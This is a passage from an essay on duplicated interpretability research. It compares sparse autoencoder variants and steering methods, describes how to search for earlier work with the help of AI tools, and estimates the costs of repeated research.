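The method's name made its connection to probing harder to see, and Casper thought "contrastive probing" would be a better one. The paper hardly mentioned earlier research on probes, although other people had already trained some without labels. This is a weaker example than superposition, because Casper called his own objections nitpicks, found the method promising, and did not identify an earlier paper with the same loss.

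Casper's broadest example was the study of circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular behaviours. He argued that guessing what program a circuit implements is much like program synthesis, in which computers write programs to fit a description or a set of examples. Textbooks in that field already explained why the problem becomes hard for large programs. He thought circuits researchers avoided this difficulty by studying tasks simple enough for a person to write the program by hand.

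Several readers objected. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong for the circuits case, and that solutions to toy problems have often led to theories that worked on real ones. Casper replied that the toy problems here were fundamentally easier, and that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend towards competitive practical tools.

Another reader saw nothing wrong with two groups studying the same idea under different names. This reader said academics always complain that somebody failed to cite their favourite work, and that restating an idea from scratch can move a field forward. The reader would see a problem if someone claimed a result as new when a particular earlier paper already contained it. In the reader's experience, many people work on the same topic but few do exactly the same technical work. Casper answered that the different terminology had confused and limited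 him personally. He added that disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks, while the safety community had not.

The argument then turned to whether reframing is productive. One reader thought Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it, and Casper (posting as scasper) asked to hear a stronger one. He later accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it is reliably good. He thought the new vocabulary around superposition had done harm by cutting newcomers off from older work.

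One reader rightly asked for a particular earlier paper as evidence that a method already exists. For superposition, the earlier work on entanglement is only a partial match, because a network can mix concepts together without representing more concepts than it has neurons. Activation patching is a clearer case of duplication, because the earlier papers used the same operation on the same kind of network. There is still some case for reframing an existing idea. The newer papers on superposition led many people to SAEs, which the entanglement literature had not done, although anyone who knew the 2016 result might have reached SAEs sooner.

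### Where the earlier work is

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the problem to two research communities that mostly read different work. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image-recognition networks. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer, so reverse engineering was a departure. In 2021 his group moved to language models, whose internals academics had been analysing since about 2016. Those academics had had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

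Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their research on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many academics therefore didn't know the work existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

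The newcomers' papers then began appearing at academic conferences, and academics complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing.

Anyone looking for earlier work therefore has to check both literatures. Many older forum posts never became papers, and the comments can also reveal related work. A comment under Noa Nabeshima's post, for example, was the first public sign of the second Matryoshka SAE project. Workshop papers often describe an idea a year or more before the full version. Public training libraries are also worth checking, because a programmer can add a variant as an option and never write it up. Searching the code for the operation, such as a sort followed by a cutoff, may find the variant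 even if the option has an unhelpful name.

### How well AI tools find earlier work

AI search tools look well suited to this job, since they can match a description to a paper that uses none of the same words. Some of the best results come from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and a public website tracks which are still open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used the language model GPT-5 to look for existing solutions, and reported in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it had found published solutions to 10 problems the website did not list as solved. Mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on such problems.

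AI systems rediscover known solutions without noticing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public record of AI work on Erdős problems to June 2026. AI systems produced about 60 results with little human help for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, people found comparable work only afterwards, so nearly three in ten of these apparently new results had a precedent. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

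Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern, and compared the results with 102 articles that researchers had already collected. The best tool found 42 and the worst found 7. Together they found 57 and missed 44%.

Most of the missing articles were hard to access. With a university library login, one tool found 82 articles instead of 42, and another found 79 instead of 15. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Interpretability papers are mostly free to read, so a search for recent ones should find a larger share. A search of older fields may not, because much of that work is in subscription journals. The tools also had an exact phrase to look for, which someone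 checking for a rediscovery usually lacks.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) studied copying in which the wording had changed. They asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method closely matched one or two existing papers or borrowed heavily from a few without credit, and the original authors confirmed it. The figure was 36% including cases where the original authors couldn't be reached. One proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a published paper. Asking the experts to assume copying may have made them too suspicious, but the original authors' confirmations guard against that for the 24%.

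Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether AI tools could catch such copying. They had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given a proposal and its source together, the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o caught 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51%. OpenScholar, a research search tool, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they received. The language models' lower scores with search suggest that finding the right paper was harder than recognising it, though these were 2024 models and newer ones are much better.

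*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether six frontier systems could tell if a research question had already been studied. When the models could search the web and had to answer yes or no, their accuracy was 89% to 99%, with studied and open questions weighted equally. In another test, the models could not search, and Zyskind gave them four papers on the right topic but withheld the one that answered the question. GPT-6 Astra then wrongly judged 32% of the studied questions to be open, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 misjudged 45%. When the list included the paper that answered the question, these error rates were 0% for Astra and 2% for Sonnet.

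### Judging what the tools find

A tool that is too suspicious creates a different problem, because a team may abandon an idea that is actually new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested the novelty checks that automated research systems use to filter their own ideas. They disguised 95 published papers in four ways each, making 380 false proposals, and included the original in a list of up to 20 papers. They then removed the original and ran the checks again. They also tried 400 AI-generated ideas that human researchers went on to pursue at least in part. Some of the results were:

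| Check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Still rejected without the original | Later-pursued ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first filter caught every disguised paper only because it rejects nearly everything. Gupta and Pruthi had used a filter from the same project with an older model and a live search, and it removed about 1% of proposals. ClaimNov, which Liu's team built, splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work. It did best overall, with CoI-Agent close behind. But every check worked from a short list, so these results don't show how well any of them would search the whole literature.

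Identifying the right earlier paper was harder still. Liu and colleagues took 160 papers, each with a contribution that a human reviewer had said was already in a particular earlier work. For each paper, they put that work on a list of about 20. ClaimNov ranked it first for only 21% of the papers, compared with 37% for a simple measure of text similarity. A researcher should therefore read several of the closest papers, even if the tool points strongly to one.

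An AI's judgement of novelty can also depend heavily on how the request is worded. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) asked AI judges to choose the more novel of two research ideas. Telling a judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, could change its verdict on more than half the pairs. Letting the judges read related papers or reason for longer helped little.

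Zyskind found a similar problem in ordinary answers. Forty of the questions came from conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept those papers out of the searches. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of these questions to be open, but it said so clearly in only 8% of its normal answers. Most of the rest described related papers as having already done much of the research. The answers contained 43 claims that a paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

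These results suggest that a researcher can start by logging in to a library, describing the objective and operation, and asking the tool for the closest papers from each older field. It is then best to open a new session for each paper and ask which parts of the idea the paper contains and which it lacks. Asking for a yes-or-no answer with a probability is more useful than asking whether the idea is novel, which produced some of the vaguest answers in Zyskind's tests. If the tool answers "no", there is still a real chance that it failed to find the right paper. Nobody seems to have measured these error rates on interpretability research.

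### Asking people and searching again

Specialists remember work that search tools miss, and they can recognise an idea under an unfamiliar name. The best people to ask are those who wrote the two or three closest papers, anyone who has publicly suggested the idea as future work, and the maintainers of the main code libraries. If the idea resembles an older method, someone from that method's field is also worth asking. These people can often answer in a minute from a short description of the proposed method's objective and operation.

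Even a thorough search can't prove that something is new. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved first, looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports the search but adds that an earlier solution could still exist.

Repeating the search can find work that appears after a project begins. The best time is just before the expensive experiments, when the team can describe its method precisely and still change it easily. A final search before publication lets the team credit any new work and compare results. Keeping a list of the earlier queries makes both searches quick. The forums are especially worth checking because posts there can appear months before a paper.

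A literature search can't find another team's unpublished work. In the summer of 2023, Hoagy Cunningham's team could have read every paper and post on sparse coding without learning that Anthropic was training SAEs too. Asking might have helped, but a company may not let its researchers discuss current projects, and a rival may prefer not to. If nobody replies, a team still doesn't know whether someone else is about to publish.

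## Testing whether two methods are the same

A literature search often ends with a method that looks suspiciously familiar, and then somebody has to work out whether it really is the same one. There are four tests, and the cheapest come first:

1. **Function:** can both methods turn the same inputs into the same outputs?
2. **Training objective:** does training push both towards the same goal?
3. **Learned result:** do they find the same things in the model?
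4. **Behaviour on tasks:** do they do equally well at the jobs people want them for?

Two methods can be the same by one test and different by another. For example, several SAE designs from 2024 all addressed shrinkage, and two of them can compute exactly the same functions, but one of those two gave better results.

### Shrinkage

SAEs understate how strongly their latents are on because of the L1 penalty, the usual sparsity penalty in 2023, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. Consider an SAE with a single latent whose correct strength is g. If the SAE gives it strength a, the loss is

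loss = (g − a)² + λa

which is lowest at a = g − λ/2. With λ = 1, a latent that should have strength 1 gets only 0.5, an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A latent that should have strength 10 gets 9.5, and one that should have 0.4 stays off.

The ordinary encoder makes this worse because its reading for a latent is often slightly above zero even when the concept is absent. Suppose the reading is 0.3 without the concept and 2 with it. Subtracting 0.3 from every reading removes the false alarm but also reduces the true strength to 1.7. A cut-off that sets readings of 0.3 or less to zero would remove the false alarm and keep the 2 unchanged. The 2024 designs all use some kind of cut-off, so that deciding whether a latent is on no longer distorts the measurement of its strength.

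### The same function

Let p be the dot product of the activation with a latent's encoder direction. (Some designs subtract the decoder's offset from the activation first, which doesn't affect the argument.) An ordinary SAE adds a constant b to p and applies ReLU.

The Gated SAE, from a Google DeepMind team, uses one calculation to determine whether a latent is on and another to set its strength. ProLU (Taggart, 2024) keeps a latent's reading unchanged if it clears a cut-off. The JumpReLU SAE, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), adds a constant to the reading and then applies a cut-off θ. TopK, which OpenAI researchers used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), keeps the k largest readings for each input.

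| Design | The latent is on when | Its strength is then |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | p + b > 0 | p + b |
| Gated | p + b_gate > 0 and exp(r)·p + b_mag > 0 | exp(r)·p + b_mag |
| ProLU | p + b > 0 and p > 0 | p |
| JumpReLU | p + b > θ, with θ > 0 | p + b |
| TopK | p is among the k largest | p |

The Gated row describes the version with tied weights. Here "tied" means that the two calculations use the same encoder direction, apart from a positive scaling factor exp(r). (In the 2023 SAEs it meant that the encoder and decoder shared their weights.)

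The Gated and JumpReLU rows look different, but a few lines of algebra turn one into the other. The gate opens when

p > −b_gate

Since exp(r) is positive, multiplying both sides by it keeps the inequality true:

exp(r)·p > −exp(r)·b_gate

Adding b_mag to both sides gives

exp(r)·p + b_mag > b_mag − exp(r)·b_gate

The left side is the latent's strength, so the gate opens exactly when that strength exceeds a fixed threshold, θ = b_mag − exp(r)·b_gate. This is a JumpReLU whose encoder direction includes the factor exp(r). If θ is negative, the gate has no effect and the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU.

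We can check this numerically with exp(r) = 2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0.2, which give θ = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

- If p = 0.4, the gate computes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and stays shut. The JumpReLU computes 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, which is below 1.2. Both give 0.
- If p = 0.6, the gate computes 0.1 and opens. The strength is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is above 1.2. Both give 1.4.

The conversion also works in reverse, since a Gated SAE with r = 0, b_mag = b and b_gate = b − θ copies a JumpReLU SAE. So the two designs can compute exactly the same functions. That wouldn't hold if the gate and the strength used unrelated encoder directions. The Gated team tried that version too, and it did slightly worse.

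A JumpReLU SAE can copy any ProLU SAE, but not the reverse, because ProLU has a threshold and no added constant. Its b only moves the cut-off, to −b, and doesn't change the strength of a latent that is on, so doubling p doubles that strength. In the Gated example, doubling p from 0.6 to 1.2 raises the strength from 1.4 to 2.6 rather than 2.8, so no ProLU latent can reproduce it.

TopK fails the function test against all of these. Suppose k = 2 and three latents have readings of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.3. The latent at 1.0 is on. If the third latent's reading rises to 2.0, the latent at 1.0 turns off, although its own reading hasn't changed. No fixed threshold can reproduce this, because the cut-off depends on the other latents.

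Failing the function test doesn't always matter much. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK SAEs and replaced the TopK step with a fixed threshold. The two versions were equally accurate as long as L0 stayed below the k used in training. Above that, the fixed threshold did worse than TopK. Training on several values of k at once nearly removed the difference.

### One function, several names

Taggart's *ProLU* appeared on the Alignment Forum on 23 April 2024, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted the Gated SAE there two days later. In the Gated SAE paper, they credit Taggart's parallel work and thank Taggart for giving them more confidence in their results.

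Other researchers were working on similar ideas at around the same time. An OpenAI researcher commented on the post by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that gating was an interesting way to learn the JumpReLU threshold, and that OpenAI was working in related directions because of similar intuitions about shrinkage. OpenAI's TopK paper followed in June. Another commenter had tried a smoothed version of the cut-off, with less clear gains. A member of the Gated team wrote that the two lead researchers had turned a blog post into a paper and rerun all the experiments in a two-week sprint.

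Kishore Konda, Roland Memisevic and David Krueger had used the same function ten years earlier in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014), where they called it TRec. One of them pointed this out under Taggart's post. Taggart hadn't known about the paper, apologised for not searching more thoroughly and added it to the write-up with a list of what was new. *ProLU* gives each latent its own threshold and learns the thresholds during training, neither of which TRec did.

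The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper by Benjamin Erichson and colleagues on defending networks against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool them. The Gated team cited that paper in April, and the JumpReLU team cited both it and the 2014 paper in July. TopK also had a precedent, the k-sparse autoencoder that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in 2013, but Gao's team acknowledged it.

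In 2024, two teams developed ProLU and the Gated SAE at about the same time. The two methods compute nearly the same function, and both teams rediscovered most of TRec. But a cut-off is useful only if training can find a good value for it, and the teams introduced new ways to do that.

### The same training objective

Training improves an SAE by calculating how the loss would change if each of its parameters moved slightly. Moving a cut-off θ from 1.20 to 1.21 affects only the inputs whose reading falls between those two values. The loss usually stays exactly the same, so training has no signal for which way to move θ.

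The Gated team got around this by training the gate on a task of its own:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(pᵢ + b_gate,ᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's readings, so it no longer penalises the strengths directly. The last term trains those readings to reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Without it, the gate could minimise the penalty by switching everything off. The extra term makes each training step take about 50% more compute.

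Taggart kept a sparsity penalty on the strengths and invented substitute gradients for the threshold (gradients determine which way training moves each number). The two versions of these gradients gave SAEs with the same function but different training. Taggart suspected that the improvement might come less from the shape of the function than from the substitute gradients, which happened to push towards fewer latents being on.

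The JumpReLU SAE penalises the number of latents that are on:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents on)

In the toy activation with latents at strengths 5 and 10, and with λ = 1, lowering both strengths by 0.3 cuts the L1 penalty from 15 to 14.4. The new penalty stays at 2, so it doesn't reward shrinking them. To train the threshold θ, the team relied on the *average* loss over many inputs, which does change smoothly. Raising θ switches off latents that were just above it. Switching off each one lowers the penalty by λ but also makes the copy a little worse or better. The team estimated the net effect from readings within a narrow window around θ.

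TopK needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes how many latents are active. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a term that revives latents that have stopped activating.

Two experiments in the Gated paper show how much the objective matters when the function stays the same. In one, the team removed the scaling factor exp(r), which the algebra above shows is unnecessary because a JumpReLU SAE can be copied with r = 0. The trained SAEs still became slightly worse. In the other, the team took a trained ordinary SAE, froze its directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. The result had the same form as a Gated SAE and no longer had shrinkage, but it closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs. Most of the benefit came from the better directions learned in Gated training.

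Comparisons between designs also show the effect of training. Gao's team published the first broad comparison in June 2024. With 32,768 latents, TopK copied activations more accurately than ReLU or ProLU at the same L0, and about as accurately as Gated. When the team put the copies from larger SAEs back into GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, TopK worsened its predictions the least.

In July, the JumpReLU team trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on activations from three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations consistently more faithfully than the Gated SAEs, and at least as faithfully as the TopK SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs can compute the same functions, so the difference in faithfulness between them must come from training.

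ProLU was missing from the July comparison because Gao's team had already found that it performed worse than Gated and TopK. Its function differs from JumpReLU's by only one constant per latent. That seems too small a difference to explain why ProLU did worse than TopK while JumpReLU matched it, but neither comparison tested this directly. Each new design also finished first or joint first in its own team's comparison, which is a little suspicious because people tend to tune their own method best. Shared tests such as SAEBench reduce that problem.

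Whether ProLU and Gated SAEs are near-identical depends on what you take as the main result. Both teams found that separating a latent's cut-off from its strength improves SAEs, so the two methods are duplicates with respect to that finding. But someone choosing which one to train should treat them as different methods.

### The same learned result

Even two runs of the same method produce SAEs with some different latents, which complicates the obvious way to compare two trained SAEs, counting the latents they share. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures how much the runs differ.

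Researchers trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the training seed. The latents come out in a different order each time, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs off latents from the two SAEs to make their directions as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.48.

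Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared between runs if it had the same partner when they compared encoder directions as when they compared decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents met this test, and on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% did. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight runs.

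At least one of the unmatched latents was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted quite well when it would activate. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

A team comparing methods A and B should train each with at least two seeds, then measure the overlap between runs of A, between runs of B, and between runs of A and runs of B. Suppose runs of A overlap by 42% and runs of B by 45%. An overlap of 41% between A and B would then be little sign that the methods learn different things, while 15% would show a real difference. Without the same-method figures, 41% would look like strong evidence that A and B were different.

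The baseline has to come from the designs being compared. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Overlap also fell as SAEs got larger or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Earlier researchers had reported more than 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

Counting matched latents can also understate how much two SAEs agree. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The highest cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other is 0.67, so no latents count as shared. But both SAEs have found the same three-dimensional space and divided it into different directions.

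Something like this seems to happen in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than 42%, but the model was different, the SAEs had half as many latents, and the team compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

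The unstable latents rarely matched one by one, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Because they were active less often, the team switched off four of them for every stable one. This still harmed the copies and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off the stable latents did. Many unstable latents responded to surface details such as fragments of words. If two methods differ mainly in latents like these, the difference may not matter to anyone using them, so it is worth checking which latents fail to match as well as how many.

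### The same behaviour on tasks

Two methods with similar scores on one measure can still differ on another. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs damaged GPT-2's predictions less than other designs did at the same reconstruction error, apparently because TopK's errors were in parts of the activations that GPT-2 relies on less.

Some measures also give almost every method a similar score. One common score measures how much of a model's performance survives when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, with 0% set at the performance left when zeros replace it. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but the reconstruction made GPT-4's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Two SAEs could therefore both score 98% and still differ greatly.

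Two SAE designs may differ clearly in accuracy but seem the same to a researcher who only wants to read the latents. For the Gated paper, people rated latents from Gated and ordinary SAEs as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which SAE each came from. The Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the JumpReLU study, five people rated 405 latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and the ratings were again similar across designs.

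The one difference a user might notice was that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents, so a random sample of a few hundred would probably have missed them.

The task test has to use the task people care about. A team that wants accurate reconstructions has good reason to prefer JumpReLU SAEs to Gated SAEs, but a team that wants a list of readable latents could reasonably treat them as the same method.

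### Steering methods

Steering vectors make a simpler example because most of them involve no training. Three approaches from 2023 are often presented as separate methods:

- **Activation addition**, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, takes a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one from the other.
- **Contrastive activation addition**, from Nina Panickssery and colleagues, does this for many pairs of prompts and averages the differences.
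- **Representation engineering**, from Andy Zou and colleagues, is a broader family of methods. One of its main techniques also collects differences between contrasting prompts, but then finds the main direction along which they vary.

The first two have the same formula. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations on the two sides of a pair, the vector is

v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻) = (average of a⁺) − (average of a⁻)

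and activation addition is the case with one pair. The way they use the vector differs, however. Turner's team added it near the beginning of the prompt, while Panickssery's team added it at every position after the user's prompt. The two methods pass the function test for making a vector and fail it for applying one.

Representation engineering uses the main direction of the differences, the one with the largest average squared component, and this only sometimes matches their average. If half of the differences are (2, 1) and half are (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and the main direction is also horizontal because 2² is greater than 1². If the differences are instead (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average is still (2, 0), but the main direction is vertical because 3² is greater than 2². The two calculations give nearly the same vector, apart from its length, when the differences are similar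 across pairs, but they can give completely different vectors when the differences vary a lot in some unrelated way.

When methods have no training objective to compare, the choice of prompts plays much the same role. Two teams can use the same formula and still get different "honesty" vectors if one uses true and false statements while the other tells the model to lie. A researcher can get a baseline like the one from training seeds by splitting one set of prompts in half, computing a vector from each half and measuring the cosine between them. If two methods' vectors are about as similar as the vectors from the two halves, the methods have probably found the same direction. A fair test of their effects on behaviour needs the same layer, the same positions and vectors of the same length. Otherwise, one method may look better simply because it changes the activations more.

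### What a shared framework proves

Theorists sometimes show that many methods fit into one framework, but this doesn't prove that the methods are the same. The most ambitious example in interpretability is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since the early 2020s. It defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing the variable must have the same effect on the algorithm's output as changing those activations has on the network's output.

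For example, suppose someone thinks a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. Then they take the activation that supposedly holds 4 + 5 and copy it into the first run. If the description is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

That experiment is activation patching. Geiger's team showed that the same language also covers causal mediation analysis, causal tracing, steering, SAEs and several other methods. They all choose some part of the network's activations and describe what happens when it changes:

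activation patching: a → a′

steering: a → a + v

switching off an SAE latent: a → a − f·d

Here a′ is the activation from another input, v is the steering vector, and f and d are the latent's strength and direction. Writing methods this way makes it easy to spot duplicates with different names, such as causal tracing and causal mediation analysis.

The notation also shows where methods differ. On any single input, patching is the same as steering with v = a′ − a. But a′ − a changes from one input to the next, while a steering vector stays fixed. Fitting both methods into causal abstraction proves that they intervene on activations, but it doesn't prove that they are the same intervention or show which one works better.

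*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about SAEs. It describes ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders using one mathematical operation, projection, which moves a point to the nearest point in a permitted set. The encoders differ in the set they use or in how they combine projections, so each works best when concepts are arranged in a particular way inside the model. ReLU and JumpReLU need a flat boundary between a concept and everything else. TopK can handle some curved boundaries, but it gives every input the same number of latents, even though some concepts need more than others.

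In experiments on artificial data and on activations from real models, the SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues concluded that the designs are not interchangeable, and they used the framework to build a new design that could handle both problems. Their classification leaves out differences that matter for other purposes. For example, it gives ReLU and JumpReLU the same assumption about concepts, although JumpReLU's cut-off exists to fix a fault in ReLU.

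## What duplicated work costs

When two teams build the same tool, the most visible loss is usually the second team's working time and computing. Reviewers also have to judge another similar paper, and users have to find out how the two versions differ. The field loses whatever the second team would otherwise have studied.

### Time and computing

Training a single SAE can take little compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one for a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100, a common data-centre chip.

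Large suites require far more resources. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models and released publicly. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. By a rough estimate, one A100 running at 40% of its top speed would need 16 years to do that much. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 22 million gigabytes).

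If another team repeated such a project, only the part it could have reused would count as waste:

waste = what the second project cost − what it would have cost with the first team's results in hand

Suppose a team spends 1,000 chip-hours training SAEs on Gemma 2 and 500 more testing whether they detect harmful text. It could have downloaded the SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and run only the tests, so it wasted 1,000 hours. A team working on a different language model would have needed to train its own SAEs anyway, so it would have wasted nothing. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models and also checked one of their findings on existing SAEs from *Gemma Scope*'s successor.

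The same calculation applies to working time, although people keep some of what they learn. A student who spends three months rebuilding a published SAE has produced nothing new, but now knows how to train one and what tends to go wrong. That is probably a reasonable use of time for a first project, but an experienced team would learn much less from the same work.

### Incompatible names and code

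A second name for the same method makes the earlier work harder to find, but a footnote can fix that. Incompatible code is a bigger problem because it creates extra work for every new paper. Scores obtained with different code, training data and language models are rarely comparable, so anyone with a new design has to retrain the old ones to compare them with it.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much work a duplicate project can repeat. Ordinary SAEs need one latent for "pressure too high" and another for "pressure too low". The researchers extended the Gated SAE to allow latents with negative strength, so that one latent can cover both. To make a fair comparison, they rewrote two earlier designs in their own code. Training the ordinary Gated SAE at just one size took 144 runs, with eight sparsity settings and three seeds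 at each of six places across two language models. All their experiments, including failed ones, took about 4,200 hours on cloud machines, each with a chip less powerful than an A100.

Retraining old designs has some value as a check on them, and it has produced two results that quoting scores from the original papers would have missed. Raising the sparsity penalty should reduce L0, but at one of the six places the Gated SAE's L0 fell to about 14 and then rose to around 20 as the penalty increased. This happened with all three seeds. Delisle and Tan retrained five existing designs on eight models and checked whether the 50 latents that mattered most to a model's predictions reappeared with a different seed. On GPT-2, 5.5% of them reappeared for TopK SAEs and 100% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

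ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-processing conferences, tells its reviewers to encourage reimplementations because many experiments in the field are hard to replicate.

### Reviewers' and readers' attention

Each near-duplicate paper also needs reviewers, who are already scarce. Submissions to ICLR, one of the three main machine-learning conferences, rose 70% from 11,672 in 2025 to 19,814 in 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*. The chairs of ICLR 2027 wrote that a field growing this fast may not have enough experts to read everything. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee.

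Most of this growth has nothing to do with duplication, but it makes every unnecessary paper a greater burden, and it seems likely to continue. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) found that a coding agent could turn a few existing papers and a general outline of the research process into a plausible submission within a few hours. Writing a near-duplicate therefore now takes very little effort, but a human expert still needs about as long as before to judge one, and perhaps longer, since the reviewer has to work out what differs.

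Some authors duplicate their own work. ICLR's 2026 chairs reported possible cases of people submitting several slightly different versions of one paper without mentioning the others. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which can be a paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer.

Readers have a similar problem after publication. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of SAE research on language, collected 199 records up to October 2026, merged five pairs of duplicate or overlapping versions, and kept 138 studies, mostly from 2024 onwards. At one hour per study, a newcomer would need about three and a half weeks of full-time reading, and the survey covers only part of the SAE literature.

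### Lost credit

Researchers tend to worry most about being scooped, which is when another team publishes the same result first. The best measurements of its effects come from *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025). The paper studies structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides the data until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases where two or more teams uploaded the same structure before they could see each other's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They counted the first team to have its structure released as the winner.

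Since both teams had already finished the work, the comparison shows what a team loses by coming second. Stronger teams might win more often, which could bias the comparison, but the results of races were hard to predict, and Hill and Stein adjusted for differences between the teams.

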